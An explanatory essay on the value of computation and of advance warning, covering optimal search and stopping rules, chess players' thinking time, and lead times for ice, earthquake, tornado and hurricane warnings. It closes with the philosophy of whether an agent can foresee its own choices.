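The *value of computation* is the expected improvement in a decision from thinking further, minus the loss caused by the delay. An agent should keep thinking while this value is positive, then act. Like information, thinking has value only if it might change what the agent does.

*The Economic Value of Analysis and Computation* (Matheson, 1968) treated choosing a calculation as itself a decision, and compared several ways of analysing a problem to find the most economical. I. J. Good, who had shown that free information can't hurt a lone planner, proposed in 1971 that a rational agent should take into account the resources its deliberation uses. Russell and Subramanian describe how artificial intelligence researchers, including Eric Horvitz and the team of Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, later turned this idea into methods for programs.

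An agent that judges each step of thinking separately can stop too soon. In chess, looking one move further ahead may change nothing, while looking five moves further reveals a checkmate. The agent has to estimate what a longer stretch of thinking might be worth, which is harder.

### Checking ten plans a minute

Suppose an agent in the bell-curve model, where the average plan is worth 0, can foresee the results of ten plans a minute, and the prize shrinks by 0.1 for each minute the agent spends looking. Each plan it checks then reduces the prize by 0.01.

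| Plans checked | Time | Best plan found (average) | Cost of delay | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 minute | 1.54 | 0.10 | 1.44 |
| 20 | 2 minutes | 1.87 | 0.20 | 1.67 |
| 40 | 4 minutes | 2.16 | 0.40 | 1.76 |
| 100 | 10 minutes | 2.51 | 1.00 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 3.24 | 10.00 | −6.76 |

If the agent has to fix the number of plans in advance, it should check about 40. If it keeps checking for more than about 29 minutes, it will on average do worse than if it had picked a plan at random at the start. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which covers only information that takes no time or other resources to get.

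The agent can do better by deciding after each check whether to continue. Each check subtracts 0.01 from the agent's result. If the best plan so far is worth 1.5, another check improves on it by 0.029 on average, so the agent should continue. If the best plan so far is worth 2.2, the average improvement is only 0.005, so it should stop. The average improvement equals the 0.01 deduction when the best plan is worth 1.94, so the best rule is to accept the first plan worth at least that much.

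Weitzman (1979) proved a general version of this rule in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*. He imagined Pandora facing a row of closed boxes, each with an unknown prize and a fee for opening it, and called the break-even figure for a box its *reservation price*. When the supply of identical boxes is endless, the reservation price also equals Pandora's expected earnings after fees. In our example, the plan the agent accepts is worth 2.32 on average, and subtracting 0.38 for the search leaves 1.94.

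The agent checks 38 plans on average, about as many as when it fixed the number in advance. It gains 0.18 because it stops early when it is lucky and keeps going when it isn't. It stops within the first minute 23% of the time and continues for more than ten minutes 7% of the time.

The agent does much better when it can check plans quickly. Its expected net result would be 0.90 at one plan a minute and 2.72 at a hundred.

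Slow foresight can even give worse results than quick guesswork. Suppose a planner without foresight has 100 plans and an instant estimate of each one's value, and the estimates have a correlation of 0.8 with the true values. If it immediately carries out the plan with the highest estimate, it averages 2.01, while an agent with foresight but no estimates averages 1.94. An agent with both should use its estimates to decide which plans to check. Checking just the top plan before committing to it raises the expected result by at least 0.12, before subtracting 0.01 for the check.

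Unlike Weitzman's Pandora, such an agent can also carry out a plan without checking it. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, showed that this option can change the order in which a searcher should open the boxes and when it should stop.

When plans differ, Weitzman's rule is to check the one with the highest reservation price first, and to stop when the best result so far beats the reservation price of every plan left. This can favour unlikely-looking plans. In his example, a company can develop two technologies before choosing one:

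- Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and will save either 100 or 55, with equal probability.
- Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240. Otherwise it saves nothing.

With interest at 10% per period, developing only alpha is worth 55.5 and developing only omega is worth 19.7. Yet the company should develop omega first, which has an expected value of 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. If omega succeeds, the company can skip alpha, and if omega fails, it can still develop alpha. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) explains that in a similar case, the searcher learns more about what to do next by opening the riskier box first. The gain here is tiny, but the reasoning applies to anyone with slow foresight. An agent that will see a plan's result before committing to it hardly needs to worry about how bad the plan might be,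 so it should check long shots early.

### Deadlines and expiring plans

If the agent must act within two minutes, it can check at most 20 plans. Weitzman's rule still holds for a limited number of identical boxes, so the agent should still stop at the first plan worth at least 1.94. But 59% of the time it won't find one and must take the best it has seen. Its expected net result falls from 1.94 to 1.69. Checking all 20 plans regardless would bring 1.67, so knowing when to stop now adds only about 0.02.

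A deadline reduces the expected result much more when a few plans are worth far more than the rest. In the earlier model of rare big winners, an agent with the same speed and cost of checking should hold out for a plan worth 100. Only one plan in 10,000 is that good, so the search would take almost 17 hours on average. The agent could expect a net result of 100 without a deadline, but only about 7.8 with two minutes to search. The deadline therefore cuts the expected result by 92%, compared with 13% in the bell-curve case. The figure of 100 is an idealisation, since no real prize can keep shrinking at a steady rate forever, but the contrast doesn't depend on its exact size.

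So far, the agent could always go back to a plan it had already checked. Often it can't. For example, a flat that someone viewed in the morning may have a tenant by the afternoon. Losing this option makes no difference to the agent in the bell-curve example if it has no deadline, because it never goes back anyway. But it matters under a two-minute deadline. The agent has to accept or reject each plan on the spot, like the gambler with his boxes, and should lower its standards as time runs out. It should accept the first plan only if it is worth at least 1.52. This threshold falls to 1.27 with ten plans left to check, and to 0.39 with one left. If the agent rejects them all, it carries out an unchecked plan, which is worth 0 on average.

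| Conditions | Expected net result |
|---|---|
| No deadline, number of checks fixed in advance | 1.76 |
| No deadline, agent free to stop at any time | 1.94 |
| Two minutes, plans stay available | 1.69 |
| Two minutes, plans expire once rejected | 1.53 |

A plan can also become impossible while the agent is working it out. A car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 83 metres in five seconds. If its navigation program takes five seconds to find a route, the program should plan from the point 83 metres ahead, or the first turn may already be behind the car. Foresight of circumstances helps because an agent that knows what its situation will be when it finishes thinking can ignore plans that will no longer be possible.

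Sometimes an agent can act before it has finished planning. The removal firm can load the first van while it works out what to put in the others, though it may then have to accept a badly loaded van.

### The best program for a slow machine

Many computer programs can stop at any moment and give the best answer they have found so far. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy named these *anytime algorithms* in 1988. Chess programs often work this way, looking one move ahead, then two, then three, until their time is up. A program's *performance profile* shows how good its answer will be if it stops at a given time. For the agent that checks ten plans a minute, the profile is 1.54 after one minute and 1.87 after two. Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein later studied how to combine such programs into larger systems.

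One agent can do better than another when time is short but worse when time is plentiful. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) therefore proposes judging a system by its performance over a range of work budgets. By this standard, two agents can have the same foresight and still differ in much of what determines how well they will do.

Russell and Subramanian work out how a program should use its time when it can choose between several methods. Suppose one method takes two seconds and gives an answer worth 0.2, another takes five seconds and gives one worth 0.5, and a third takes seven seconds and gives one worth 0.7. If the program knows the deadline, it should run the best method that will finish in time.

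If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, running the three methods in order earns 0.25 on average. Running only the five-second method also earns 0.25, and running only the seven-second method earns 0.21. If the program could foresee each deadline, and nothing else, it would average 0.37, almost 50% more than 0.25.

This example assumes that the program notices the deadline when it arrives and can answer at once. People often get no signal that a deadline has arrived. Russell and Subramanian mention the researcher who keeps improving a paper and risks being "scooped" by a rival.

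These calculations are examples of bounded optimality, which means using the program that scores highest on average when a given machine runs it in a given environment. Such a program always exists, even when no machine could find the best action in time. A computer with fixed memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one must have the highest average score. In chess, that program will sometimes play inferior moves because finding better ones would take too long.

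### What chess players do with their time

Chess players see the whole board, but they have to work out where each move leads and can't be sure how the opponent will reply. Computers now evaluate moves better than any human, so researchers can measure how much players gain from extra time.

Top chess players play only a little worse when they have to hurry. In 2003, Chabris and Hearst compared grandmasters' games at about three minutes per move with the same players' games at less than 30 seconds per move. According to Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, the players made 5.02 blunders per thousand moves in the slow games and 6.85 in the fast ones. A blunder was a move that a computer rated at least one and a half pawns worse than its own choice. Over 40 moves, that is about one blunder every five slow games and a little more than one every four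 fast games.

Chabris and Hearst considered the 36.5% increase in blunders substantial and took it as evidence that searching ahead matters. Gobet replied that the increase was small given that players had less than a sixth of the time, and that experts must therefore rely mainly on recognising familiar patterns. He also pointed out that the computer detected only gross mistakes, whereas strong players often lose through an accumulation of small ones, so the figures may understate the harm from hurrying. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, which Gobet wrote with Herbert Simon in 1996, supports his view that experts rely mainly on recognition. It reports that a top grandmaster was only slightly weaker when he played about half a dozen strong opponents at once.

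Time seems to matter most when very little is left. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) analysed errors in several million recorded chess games, using positions that computers had solved completely. Pacific Standard's *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?* reports that the difficulty of the position mattered more than the player's skill, and that time pressure affected error rates only when players had less than ten seconds for a move.

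These averages include many moves that need little thought. In *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues compared two positions that had each come up more than 12,000 times. In one, deep and shallow computer searches found the same move, and players with more time did no better. In the other, the deep search found a move that raised the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points. Players with more time chose better moves in that position, up to a point, and weaker players improved the most. Two positions are a small sample, but the result suggests why studies that average over all moves find so little effect.

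More thinking doesn't always lead to better play. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023), 30 people played a more complicated version of noughts and crosses with 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. The researchers fitted a model to their moves to estimate how far ahead they planned. With more time, players planned further ahead but didn't play any better. According to the model, they also overlooked more of what was on the board, which cancelled out the benefit.

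Practice helped players more than extra thinking time did. In a second experiment, players improved by about 90 rating points over five sessions while playing faster. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. Gobet cites the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who found that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. An expert with foresight would presumably also waste less of it on poor plans.

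People also seem to spend their time roughly where thinking helps most. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) examined about 12.5 million games. For each position, they compared the moves a chess program chose after a shallow search and a deep one, and calculated how much the deep search's move improved the chance of winning. In ten-minute games, players spent about 6.7 seconds longer thinking when the improvement was 40 percentage points than when there was none. In one-minute games, the difference was about two-thirds of a second. The correlation between thinking time and improvement was weak, typically between 0.1 and 0.2, and somewhat higher among stronger players.

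Players also thought longer when the best move was uncertain, even if the obvious move turned out to be right. This is sensible, because they couldn't know beforehand that thinking wouldn't change their move. But Russek and colleagues calculated how quickly the chance of winning falls as the clock runs down, and found that players speed up less than an ideal player would.

Slow decisions may be worse than fast ones because people take longer over problems they find difficult, as Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2022) note. This could explain why faster moves in professional tournaments were better on average, as Neuroscience News' *Thinking Longer Leads to Worse Decisions* reports. Players choose how long to think, so the correlation doesn't show that a player would have done better by moving sooner.

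### Deciding how long to think

Working out the value of computation itself takes computation. An agent deciding how long to think must first think about that question, and perhaps decide how long to spend on it too, in a regress that seems endless. Russell and Subramanian accept that the problem is real, and say that choosing the best sequence of thoughts is often harder than the original decision.

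Russell and Subramanian judge whole programs instead of single acts of deliberation. A program's average score already reflects any time it spends deciding how long to think. If a simple rule for stopping scores higher than an elaborate one, the best program will use the simple rule. This leaves no further level of deliberation to consider, but someone still has to find the best program. Russell and Subramanian show how to do this for simple tasks such as sorting mail. For harder tasks, they propose accepting a program that would match the best one if its machine were faster by some fixed factor.

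A designer can also do some of the reasoning about when a program should think before the program runs. Russell and Wefald developed a way to do this, which lets the program make quick estimates while it runs. People may acquire similar habits through practice. Russek and colleagues assume only that chess players behave roughly as if they had weighed whether thinking was worthwhile, not that they do so consciously.

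In many problems, a rough answer is good enough. In the bell-curve example, an agent does best by stopping at the first plan worth at least 1.94. If it uses 1.8 or 2.1 instead, it loses less than 0.04, which is the amount it would lose from 24 seconds of delay. An agent that already knows roughly where to stop shouldn't spend even half a minute looking for a more exact figure.

This rule works only if the agent knows roughly how the values of its plans are distributed. If a few plans were worth far more than the rest, an agent using the same rule would settle for the first plan worth at least 1.94 and end up with about 3.8 on average, instead of the 100 it could have expected. It would do better to spend several hours finding out that the rule was wrong.

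## How early must a warning come to be of use?

An agent that knows what is coming and has chosen the right response may still run out of time to carry it out. Someone who foresees a flood ten minutes ahead can move the car uphill but can't empty the ground floor. Someone with hours to spare may still not get out, because they have no car or their family refuses to leave. Most of the evidence on how much these limits matter comes from weather and earthquake warnings.

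### When protection is worth its price

Meteorologists often measure the value of a forecast with the *cost-loss model*, which goes back at least to 1922, as Richardson explains in *Predictability and economic value*. Suppose a harmful event has probability p and causes a loss L unless the agent has paid C for protection beforehand. Without a forecast, the agent can protect itself every time, which costs C, or never, which costs pL on average. It should choose whichever is cheaper. With a perfect forecast, it pays for protection only when the event is coming, which costs pC on average. Therefore:

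Gain from a perfect forecast = min(C, pL) − pC

This is the value of perfect information for a choice between two actions.

If C is less than pL, an agent without a forecast always protects itself. A perfect forecast saves it the cost of protection whenever the event doesn't happen, so the average gain is (1 − p)C, which rises as protection gets more expensive. If C is more than pL, an agent without a forecast never protects itself. The forecast then saves it L − C whenever the event happens, so the average gain is p(L − C), which falls as protection gets more expensive. The gain is therefore largest when C = pL, where always protecting and never protecting cost the same on average.

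Richardson reports that one study put C/L at 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. Suppose a council pays £1,000 to grit its roads for a night, and ice on untreated roads does £8,000 of damage.

| Chance of ice | Always grit | Never grit | Perfect forecast | Gain from forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | £1,000 | £160 | £20 | £140 |
| 5% | £1,000 | £400 | £50 | £350 |
| 12.5% | £1,000 | £1,000 | £125 | £875 |
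| 25% | £1,000 | £2,000 | £250 | £750 |
| 50% | £1,000 | £4,000 | £500 | £500 |

In the model, protection prevents the whole loss. If grit prevented only half the damage, the forecast would be worth £375 instead of £875 when the chance of ice is 12.5%. If grit prevented none of it, the forecast would be worth nothing.

Real forecasts are uncertain, and the agent should protect itself whenever the probability of the bad event exceeds C/L. The council should therefore send out its lorries whenever the chance of ice is above 12.5%, even though many of those trips will be unnecessary.

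*Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) scores a real forecast by the share of a perfect oracle's savings that it achieves. In Richardson's example, from the winter of 2001–02, yes-or-no forecasts of rain five days ahead achieved up to 40% of the possible savings for users with a cost-loss ratio (C/L) of about 0.3. Users with a C/L below 0.2 or above 0.6 gained nothing from the same forecasts. Forecasts have improved since then, but one that helps one user can still be useless to another.

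### The time an action takes

Now suppose gritting the roads takes three hours. A perfect forecast that arrives two hours before the ice is too late for gritting, but the council could still close its steepest hill. Closing it takes 20 minutes, costs £400 in delays and prevents £2,400 of the damage. The table shows what a perfect forecast is worth per night when the chance of ice is 12.5%.

| Lead time | Best response to ice | Value of forecast |
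|---|---|---|
| Under 20 minutes | None | £0 |
| 20 minutes to 3 hours | Close the hill | £250 |
| 3 hours or more | Grit the roads | £875 |

The value of a warning rises in steps, because extra time helps only when it makes another action possible. A warning two hours and fifty minutes ahead is worth no more than one twenty minutes ahead, but a three-hour warning is worth three and a half times as much. A week's notice is worth no more than three hours' notice, unless the council can think of a better action that takes a week. The warning must also leave time for any thinking the council still has to do.

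### Seconds before an earthquake

Earthquake warning systems detect earthquakes that have already begun, rather than predict them, and send alerts that can arrive before the shaking. In one scenario, San Francisco could get as much as 48 seconds' notice if the alert went out as soon as weak shaking seemed likely there, according to Route Fifty's *The Limits of Earthquake Early-Warning Alerts* (2018). If the system waited until very strong shaking seemed likely, the city would get only 8 seconds.

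The delay in earthquake warnings comes from the way earthquakes grow. *The limits of earthquake early warning* (2018), a study led by the seismologist Sarah Minson, explains that an earthquake can't shake a distant place strongly until it has grown very large. The study assumes that nobody can tell at the start how large an earthquake will become, so people who want an early alert must accept many alerts for earthquakes that turn out to be harmless.

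Minson told Science News, in *False alarms may be a necessary part of earthquake early warnings*, that users have to weigh the cost of acting against the damage they want to prevent, as in the cost-loss model. Getting under a desk takes little effort, so it makes sense even if strong shaking is unlikely. PreventionWeb's *Early earthquake warning! New study examines safety potentials and limits* lists other easy actions that take only seconds, such as slowing trains, putting down chemicals or saws, and backing away from warehouse racks. A few seconds is not enough time to evacuate a hospital or strengthen its walls.

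The people who most need an earthquake warning often get none, because close to where the earthquake starts, the shaking arrives before any alert can. The United States Geological Survey (USGS, 2020) notes that most deaths and injuries happen where shaking is severe, and that such places are typically inside this "blind zone". When an earthquake hit Ridgecrest, California, in July 2019, a warning system was already running, but the most damaged area was in the blind zone and received no warning.

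Even an hour of foresight would help these people greatly, because they could walk out of their buildings and wait in the open. Hurricane forecasts already give people days to prepare, so perfect foresight would add less there.

### Minutes before a tornado

Earlier warnings don't always seem to save more lives. In *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times and Tornado Casualties* (2006), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties at different lead times with those in tornadoes that struck without warning, using US tornadoes between 1986 and 2002. They found that warnings reduced injuries by more than 40% at some lead times. Deaths fell as the lead time increased to about 15 minutes, but with longer lead times there were more deaths than with no warning.

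Only about 300 of the more than 18,000 tornadoes killed anyone, and a few very deadly ones had a large effect on the result. In Live Science's *Early Tornado Warnings Not Always Helpful*, Simmons offers several explanations:

- The largest tornadoes stay on the ground longest and are the easiest to detect, so they usually come with long warnings. They would have killed many people anyway.
- The most powerful tornadoes destroy ordinary houses. Without a reinforced room, it may hardly matter whether people get two minutes' warning or an hour's.
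- People with more time may try to escape by car, which is more dangerous than staying at home. Eight of the 23 people killed in a recent outbreak had been in cars, though Simmons didn't know whether they were fleeing.

The researchers had no information on how people died, so they couldn't test these explanations directly. The first seems the most likely, since the result depends on so few storms. If it is correct, long warnings only appear to be harmful.

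Some evidence supports the third explanation too. For *A preliminary look at the social perspective of warn-on-forecast*, Hoekstra, Klockow and colleagues surveyed 320 visitors to the National Weather Center in Oklahoma. On average, the visitors wanted about 34 minutes' warning of a tornado. When they imagined having an hour instead of 15 minutes, they gave sheltering a lower priority and were slightly more likely to say they would flee. Most also said the situation would feel less life-threatening.

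Good's theorem implies that an ideal planner can't lose by hearing a warning earlier, but people can if the extra time leads them to choose a worse plan, such as driving away from a tornado. Foresight of circumstances, like the tornado's arrival time, wouldn't necessarily prevent this mistake, but foresight of consequences would if they thought to ask how the drive would end.

Others don't know what to do with the time. Krocak, Ripberger and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Hours of Advance Notice on Protective Action*, asked 3,000 American adults to imagine that a large tornado would probably hit them within the next four hours, or within the next eight. Both groups gave much the same answers. Some people with four hours said they would go straight to their shelter, as if they had only minutes. Nearly 8% of those with eight hours said they would do nothing, significantly more than in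 the four-hour group. Krocak and colleagues suggest that many people had never considered what they could do with so much time. If so, they were short of ideas, like the students who missed most of the good solutions to their parking problem.

Institutions have more use for the extra time. *Warn-on-Forecast*, from the NOAA National Severe Storms Laboratory, explains that many hospitals and nursing homes need at least 30 minutes to move patients to safety, and that large stadiums need at least as long to get their crowds out of danger. Lynch (2026) reports in *Tornado-forecast system can increase warning lead times, study finds* that American tornado warnings now come about 15 minutes ahead. An experimental system sometimes gives up to an hour's notice. The added time may be of little use to a family with a basement, but it could allow a hospital to move its patients.

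Even the new system can't guarantee that everyone survives. *Science impact* reports that in May 2024 the system showed a strong chance of violent rotation near Greenfield, Iowa, more than an hour before a tornado touched down. The researchers told the local forecasters, who also issued their own warnings, but five people died.

### A day gained on a hurricane

Evacuating a coastal city can take days, so officials must often decide before they know where a hurricane will go. *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* used a model of storm movement to calculate that if officials accept at most a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes, at least 76% of their evacuations will be false alarms. In some places the figure is over 90%. These calculations predate the latest forecasts, so the figures are probably lower now.

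The officials could also reduce false alarms by preparing faster. Regnier (2020), in *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, points out that forecasts improve as a storm approaches, so a city that needs less time to prepare can wait for a more accurate forecast. Adding a bus lane might therefore help as much as improving the forecasts.

Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes an AI model whose three-day forecasts of tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes, are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The company compares this gain to about a decade of ordinary progress.

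A city can use the extra day in two ways. If evacuation takes three days, officials can still decide three days ahead, but with the accuracy they used to have at two days, so they will order fewer unnecessary evacuations and miss fewer necessary ones. Or they can act a day earlier with the same accuracy as before, which leaves time for slower preparations.

Starting earlier also lets people choose when to travel. According to The Conversation's *Should I stay or should I go*, people need roughly ten hours for an evacuation journey. If those hours fall at night, they tend to put off leaving until morning and may then have to drive through dangerous winds, as some did during hurricanes Ivan and Sandy. An extra day would give them a chance to leave in daylight.

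The extra day is most useful if it comes early enough for officials to act on it. They issue evacuation orders and begin preparations mainly three to five days ahead. In its first real-time test, on Hurricane Erin in 2025, Google's forecasting model performed best up to three days ahead, according to Fortune (2025). But in the tests that Google DeepMind published in 2026, on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model was more accurate than its rivals throughout the five-day period.

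In *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, Molina and Rudik (2024) estimate that improvements in forecasting since 2007 have reduced the total cost of hurricanes by 19%, or about $2 billion per storm. They studied the 31 hurricanes that hit the continental United States between 2005 and 2022. Given the same wind and rain, a county suffered about $220 million more damage when forecasters underestimated the wind by 10 metres per second than when the forecast was perfect.

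This total includes the cost of preparing, so it measures what people gained after paying for protection. It also gives a rough idea of how much damage remains when people know fairly well what is coming, since they can board up windows and move boats but can't move houses.

Forecasts of ordinary weather can be valuable too, because so many people use them. Molina and Rudik cite a 2023 study by Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine, which found that halving the errors in routine temperature forecasts would save thousands of lives a year.

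### Being believed

A person who foresees a disaster can act without anyone else, but an official usually has to persuade others to act. Krocak and colleagues cite interviews after real tornadoes in which between 43% and 79% of residents, depending on the region, said they had taken action. If 60% of people respond to a perfect warning, it can prevent only about 60% of the harm it would prevent if everyone responded.

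Part of the problem is that people remember false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compares areas of the United States by the share of their tornado warnings that had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in this share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. Forecasters could avoid false alarms by issuing fewer warnings, but would then miss more tornadoes. The study found that false alarms and lead times had effects of about the same size, so trading one for the other would probably not reduce casualties.

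People would need time to learn that a perfect forecaster never raises false alarms. *What is the true value of forecasts?* models users who learn from experience whether to rely on a forecast, and finds that they gain less from it than the cost-loss model predicts. A few months of correct daily weather forecasts could earn people's trust, but a forecaster whose first public prediction was an earthquake the next day would have no track record.

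People may also believe a warning and have no good way to respond. In February 2008, tornadoes killed 57 people in the United States. UCAR's *Tornado warnings and public response* reports that investigators found most people had known about the threat and received warnings. A more accurate forecast wouldn't have helped someone who already believed the warning but had no shelter.

It is useful to ask what would have saved a particular person. Suppose a villager foresees an earthquake:

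- If she has ten seconds, she lacks time, and an earlier warning would let her walk outside.
- If she has an hour but is bedridden and alone, she lacks means, and needs someone to carry her out.
- If she has an hour and can walk, but her family won't come with her, she lacks credibility, and needs evidence that will convince them.

A much earlier warning can help with all of these. With a year's notice, the bedridden villager could arrange for help or move away, and the other could build a record of correct predictions. But no amount of notice would let either of them stop the earthquake.

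### Problems foreseen years ahead

People have occasionally tried to deal with problems long before they arrived. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked for precedents for preparing for advanced AI among 20 possible cases of people acting a decade or more in advance. It scored each case on criteria such as how early people acted, how new the threat was and how much they could learn along the way. No case scored higher than that of Leó Szilárd, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and tried to keep the research secret from Nazi Germany. The scores are rough, since one researcher spent about half an hour on each case.

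Some early warnings came long before anyone needed them. Many computers stored years as two digits and would have mistaken 2000 for 1900. AI Impacts judged this problem easy to fix, even if work started shortly before the deadline, so knowing about it decades ahead was worth little more than knowing a few years ahead.

In other cases, the person who foresaw the problem couldn't solve it alone. In his 1945 Nobel lecture, Alexander Fleming warned that if anyone could buy penicillin, people might take too little and make microbes resistant to it. AI Impacts thinks people generally took his judgement seriously, but doesn't know how much effect the warning had. Believing Fleming wasn't enough, because preventing resistance depended on the behaviour of millions of patients and doctors.

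Good warnings can also be hard to tell from bad ones. AI Impacts' list includes preparations for religious apocalypses and Paul Ehrlich's book *The Population Bomb*, whose predictions turned out wrong. Someone who foresaw a catastrophe decades away would have to compete for attention with people who were just as confident but mistaken.

Often people know what will happen but not when. AI Impacts gives Hurricane Katrina and the Fukushima nuclear disaster as examples, because each could have happened at any time but was unlikely in any given year. The cost-loss model shows why people may reasonably choose not to protect against such dangers. Suppose a flood that would do £10 billion of damage has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and protection costs £20 million a year. The average loss is only £10 million a year, so a planner without foresight shouldn't pay for protection. A planner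 who knew that the flood would come in twelve years should build a wall, if it can be finished in time and costs less than the damage it would prevent.

In nearly every case that AI Impacts examined, people had some feedback as they prepared, although it had expected to find them preparing without any chance to learn from their mistakes. Those preparing New Orleans for a hurricane like Katrina, for example, could learn from earlier storms. Long lead times are valuable partly because they allow such trial and error. An agent that could foresee consequences could learn from failures before they happened, so it might need less time to prepare.

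## Can an agent foresee its own choices, or the results of its own thinking?

A villager who foresees an earthquake can't stop it, so her forecast stays true whatever she does. But if she foresees herself staying indoors, she can make that forecast false by going outside.

In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, Askell (2019) imagines a machine that predicts what people will do next with 99% accuracy, and a test subject called Bob who does the opposite of whatever he hears he will probably do. The machine predicts Bob well as long as he can't see its predictions, but every prediction it shows him is wrong.

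Even a better machine couldn't correctly tell Bob what he will choose. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) reduces the problem to a choice between 0 and 1. Bob always chooses the opposite of the machine's prediction P, so a correct prediction would have to satisfy P = not-P, which is impossible. If the machine is programmed to print 0 whenever it is stuck, anyone who knows this can work out that Bob will choose 1. But the machine can't correct its prediction by printing 1, because Bob would then choose 0. An observer could still predict him perfectly, as long as Bob didn't learn the prediction before choosing.

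Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, thinks this shows only the obvious fact that nobody can predict an action while acting to disprove the prediction. Few people are as contrary as Bob, but anyone who foresees a future they dislike has a reason to act against the prediction, as he does.

### Futures an agent would leave alone

Feeney's *Potentials of Future-Viewing Machines* describes a robot arm that places a figurine in one of four bins. Beforehand, a future-viewing machine shows the arm's computer which bin the figurine will end up in. If the computer is programmed to use the next bin along, no prediction can be right, but if it is programmed to use the predicted bin, any of the four would be.

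Let f(x) be what an agent will do after foreseeing itself do x. The agent can foresee x only if f(x) = x, which makes x a *fixed point* of f. Bob's f has no fixed points, and the obedient robot's has four.

Randall Reams's "Principle of Satisfying Foreknowledge" (2025) applies this idea to agents with preferences, arguing that an agent can foresee only a future from which it would not deviate. Suppose an agent can open one of two boxes and keep what is inside. It expects any closed box to hold something worth about 3. Before it chooses, it foresees which box it will open and what it will find there, and it switches if the other box then seems better.

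| Red box holds | Blue box holds | What the agent can foresee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Opening the red box |
| 10 | 5 | Opening either box |
| 2 | 1 | Nothing |

In the first row, an agent that foresaw finding 2 would open the red box instead, so it can't foresee opening the blue one. In the second row, it would be content with either box. If it foresees finding 5, it will open the blue box and never learn that it missed 10. An agent that could foresee consequences could have asked about both boxes and taken the 10. An agent that foresees its own actual choice is guaranteed only a result that seems good enough, as Simon's satisficers are.

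In the third row, the agent overestimates what closed boxes hold. It would switch away from whichever box it foresaw itself opening, so it can't foresee its choice. An agent that knew what both boxes held could always foresee at least one future, the one in which it opens the better box.

Failing to foresee an event can also be informative. Feeney suggests that airlines could let a flight leave only after foreseeing its safe arrival, and otherwise cancel it and check another. This would prevent crashes, but it could also cancel flights that would have arrived safely. If managers cancel a flight whenever they foresee cancelling it, a needless cancellation is also a fixed point, because foreseeing it leads them to cancel.

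The principle has to concern what the agent would do, not just what it would prefer, because preferences don't settle what it can foresee when its options are tied. Suppose the agent knows that both boxes hold 5, so it doesn't care which one it opens. If it sticks with whatever it foresees, it can foresee opening either box. If it always switches, it can foresee opening neither. If it ignores the forecast and tosses a coin, it can foresee opening only the box that the coin will pick.

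The principle also assumes that an agent that wants to deviate will succeed. Futility Closet's *Future Perfect* (2012) reprints part of a 1968 story by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a man tries to refute a book that records his life minute by minute. He picks an entry to disprove, misremembers its time, and looks through the book to check. At 3:21 he finds the entry for 3:21, which reads "He is reading this sentence."

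Philosophers call this the banana-peel reply, after the time traveller who sets out to kill his grandfather and slips on a banana peel. One such accident is believable, but Ismael (2019) points out in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that if perfect predictors kept revealing their predictions to devices built to defy them, something would have to go wrong every time. Ismael concludes that nobody inside the world could have enough information to predict everything in it. A capable agent that often dislikes what it foresees should therefore expect to foresee very little of its own behaviour.

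Weakness of will is a more ordinary exception. Someone can foresee that they will put off a piece of work, disapprove, and put it off anyway. Such a person can foresee more of their own future than a strong-willed person can, but gets less use out of that foresight.

### Deciding what one already expects to do

If an agent foresees a choice that it is happy with, some philosophers, notably Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, would question whether it can still be deciding. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction, meaning that an agent shouldn't assign probabilities to its own options while it is deciding among them.

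Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues for this with a bet. Suppose you prefer tea to coffee, and someone offers you a bet that pays £1 if you choose tea. You should be willing to pay up to £1 for it, because you can guarantee a win by choosing tea. If the price you would pay for a bet measures how likely you think you are to win, you must be certain that you will choose tea. But then coffee is no longer a real possibility for you, and a theory of rational choice has no options left to rule out. Levi thinks that assigning probabilities to your own options would be useless for making the decision, though not contradictory.

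In *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, Hájek (2016) rejects the main arguments for this view. Other people can estimate how likely you are to choose tea, and you usually know more about yourself than they do. In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) think much of the dispute is about words. Their example is Miss Marple, who was 75% sure before lunch that the butler did it and is now thinking over new evidence. We could say that she still holds her old belief, or that she has none until she finishes thinking. Deciding what to do is similar, because your view of what you will do is still changing.

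*Prediction and Decision*, a draft by Hieronymi (2026), distinguishes whether an event is certain from whether it is beyond one's control. Someone with a 30% chance of developing an incurable genetic illness doesn't know whether they will get it, and no decision of theirs will change whether they do. Suppose instead that a close friend, whom you trust completely, says you will decide to adopt a child. You are certain of the outcome, but it still depends on your decision, and you haven't yet weighed the reasons for adopting.

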